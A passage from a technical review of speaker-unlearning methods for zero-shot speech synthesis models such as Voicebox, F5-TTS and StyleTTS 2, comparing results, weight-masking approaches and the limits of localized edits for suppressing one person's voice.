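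The developers of a competing method ran these baselines, and they had less reason to tune them than the baselines' inventors did. But the original results have no independent confirmation on Voicebox either, because three of the four researchers on Kim and colleagues' later study also worked on *Do Not Mimic My Voice*. With one speaker removed, SGU's SIM for retain speakers also varied between the two studies, from 0.586 in *Do Not Mimic My Voice* to 0.479 in the later one.

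Stopping too early probably doesn't explain TGU's poor result. In Voicebox, similarity to the opt-out speakers fell within the first tenth of training, while similarity to the retain speakers dipped and then recovered. If F5-TTS followed the same pattern, an early stop would still have left the opt-out voices well suppressed.

A more likely explanation is a difference between the models. Voicebox receives the timing of every phoneme, so the teacher's speech lines up with Ana's recording frame by frame. F5-TTS receives only padded characters and determines the timing itself. A word may come earlier or later in the teacher's speech than in Ana's recording, and the target for the gap could then repeat or omit part of a word. Lee and colleagues don't describe how they handled this.

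Their paper also states that retraining methods can't handle speakers outside the training set, but the original study's results contradict this. For speakers from another corpus, LibriTTS, SGU lowered SIM from 0.678 to 0.157 and TGU lowered it to 0.186, about as far as for speakers in the training data.

### An edit confined to the speaker pathway

Lertpetchpun and colleagues edited StyleTTS 2 by training only its diffusion module. This module produces a vector for the style of the speech, including the speaker's voice, and a decoder turns that vector and the text into sound. StyleTTS 2 uses neither codec tokens nor flow matching.

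When the module receives Ana's clip, its new target is the style vector of a randomly chosen retain speaker. In the teacher-guided version, the original module generates this vector. In the encoder-guided version, StyleTTS 2's style encoder computes it directly from a recording. A third version adds a triplet loss, which penalizes the module when its output isn't clearly closer to the target than to an opt-out speaker's style vector.

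| Opt-out speakers | Version | SIM opt-out | SIM retain | AUC | WER opt-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | teacher-guided | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 2.62% |
| 1 | encoder-guided | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 3.00% |
| 1 | encoder-guided, triplet loss | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 7.86% |
| 15 | encoder-guided | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 2.85% |
| 15 | encoder-guided, triplet loss | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 3.94% |
| 100 | encoder-guided | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 2.91% |
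| 100 | encoder-guided, triplet loss | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 5.25% |

On this verifier's scale, the unedited model scores 0.88 for the single opt-out speaker, and a stranger's voice scores about 0.63. Without the triplet loss, the edit lowers the score by less than half of that difference. With it, the score drops below a stranger's, but predicted naturalness also falls from 4.27 to 3.38 out of 5, so some of the drop is probably due to damaged speech. Lertpetchpun and colleagues suspect that the triplet loss pushes style vectors outside the range the decoder can use.

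With 100 opt-out speakers, the edited model barely distinguishes them from retain speakers. The proposed explanation is that that many opt-out voices overlap so much that moving the output away from one brings it closer to another.

The experiment didn't include the same training on all the weights, so it can't show whether the restriction helped. The restriction does leave a gap, because the frozen style encoder can still compute a style vector from Ana's clip and the frozen decoder can still use one.

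They also conclude that voices from the training data are harder to suppress than unseen ones, which might mean that the weights store something about those voices. The evidence is thin. The one-speaker test compares one seen speaker with one unseen speaker. With 15 speakers, the encoder-guided version had an AUC of 0.78 for unseen speakers and 0.77 for seen ones, and SIM for the opt-out speakers was 0.74 in both cases. With the triplet loss, the AUC was 0.81 for unseen speakers and 0.76 for seen ones, but WER for the unseen opt-out speakers was 18%.

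### Training only some of the weights

Kim and colleagues come closest to a localized weight edit in a flow-matching model. They run TGU on Voicebox but train only the 30% of weights that seem most relevant to the speaker. To choose them, they estimate how strongly each weight affects a loss with its Fisher information, roughly the average squared gradient. For the first speaker removed, the score of a weight is

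$$\text{saliency} = \frac{F_{\text{opt-out}} + \epsilon}{F_{\text{retain}} + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant. A weight with values of 4 for Ana and 8 for retain speakers scores about 0.5, while one with values of 1 and 0.1 scores about 10. The method would train the second weight before the first, although the first has more effect on Ana's voice.

The table compares this mask with training all the weights and with a simpler mask that uses only gradients on the opt-out speaker's data. Each edit removes the same speaker.

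| Weights trained | SIM opt-out | SIM retain | WER retain |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (unedited) | 0.721 | 0.649 | 2.1% |
| all | 0.164 | 0.624 | 2.3% |
| 30%, simpler mask | 0.154 | 0.592 | 2.7% |
| 30%, Fisher mask | 0.162 | 0.602 | 2.9% |
| 20%, Fisher mask | 0.158 | 0.625 | 2.8% |

Editing a fifth of the weights is enough to suppress the voice, but it doesn't preserve retain speakers any better than training every weight. Kim and colleagues didn't test a random 20% or 30% of the weights. A random selection might work just as well, since Hase and colleagues found that edits to many different layers of a language model can succeed.

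They also computed masks for five speakers and measured the overlap between each pair as the number of shared weights divided by the number in either mask. It ranged from 0.049 to 0.197, which they interpret as a sign that forgetting each speaker changes a different region of the network. But two random masks that each cover a share $p$ of the weights have an expected overlap of

$$\frac{p^2}{2p - p^2} = \frac{p}{2-p} = \frac{0.3}{1.7} \approx 0.18$$

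Their values are therefore mostly at or below chance. After the first speaker, the denominator of the saliency score also includes the Fisher information of every speaker already removed, so the method avoids reusing weights by design. Masks computed separately for each speaker would show whether the voices depend on different weights. Kim and colleagues don't report how the selected weights are distributed across Voicebox's 24 layers.

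Another experiment suggests that the edits interfere with each other. They removed each speaker from a fresh copy of the original model, then merged the weight changes by keeping the largest 20% of each and averaging those that agreed in sign. After merging the changes for three speakers, SIM was 0.396, 0.177 and 0.563, so the first and third voices had partly returned. Edits in fully separate regions should have combined without this loss, unless merging discarded small changes that mattered.

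### What a located edit would have to change

No published experiment appears to have removed one voice from a codec-token or flow-matching generator by editing only chosen layers, attention matrices, speaker-conditioning weights or a low-rank adapter. Such edits exist for image generators. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) describes methods that calculate new key and value matrices for cross-attention (the attention from image to text) without training. One method, LocoEdit, changes only the layers most responsible for a concept. These methods work on specific text embeddings, so the operator knows in advance which input to redirect.

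A speaker embedding that enters through a linear map would allow a similar edit. Let $e_A$ be the embedding of one of Ana's clips, scaled to length one, and $e_B$ an embedding of Ben. The edit

$$W' = W + (We_B - We_A)\,e_A^\top$$

gives Ana's clip exactly the output that Ben's would have had. For any other embedding $e$, it adds $(e_A \cdot e)$ times the same change. A clip of Ana from another room, with a cosine of 0.7 to the first, gets 70% of the change. So does a clip of her sister with the same cosine, and a stranger with a cosine of 0.1 gets 10%. More elaborate versions can protect a list of other speakers, but the map remains linear, so it can't make a sharp exception for one person.

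Voicebox and F5-TTS take the voice from a spectrogram that differs with every clip, so there is no fixed vector to redirect, and the weights that copy Ana's voice also copy everyone else's. An edit would have to make the network recognize Ana in any recording and respond differently, on every route by which her voice enters. If she wasn't in the training data, this *adds* information about her to the weights. TGU seems to train the network to treat a chosen speaker differently in this way, but nobody has shown which layers recognize the speaker and which change the response. Researchers could test this by restoring the original weights in one layer at a time and checking when Ana's voice comes back.

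Two other kinds of weight change apply to stored voices rather than copied ones, so undoing them wouldn't stop a zero-shot generator from copying the same person. *Fed-PISA* (2025) trains a low-rank adapter, a small addition to existing weight matrices, to capture one user's timbre and recording channel. In the flow-matching decoder, the adapter changes the query, key, value and output matrices of every attention block. This placement is a design choice, so it isn't evidence that voices are normally encoded in attention.

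*Eigenvoice Synthesis based on Model Editing for Speaker Generation* (2025) represents a speaker as the difference between a base model's weights and those of a copy fine-tuned on that person's speech.

An exception learned for one speaker may also not last. Kim and colleagues found that when TGU removed a second speaker, the first speaker's voice largely returned, because the training that protected retain speakers also rewarded copying in general. Their method blocks weight changes in directions that earlier removals used, and it kept all five voices suppressed through five removal requests. *Do Not Mimic My Voice* found that further training on enough of the opt-out speakers' recordings could bring their voices back, though the model then copied other people poorly.
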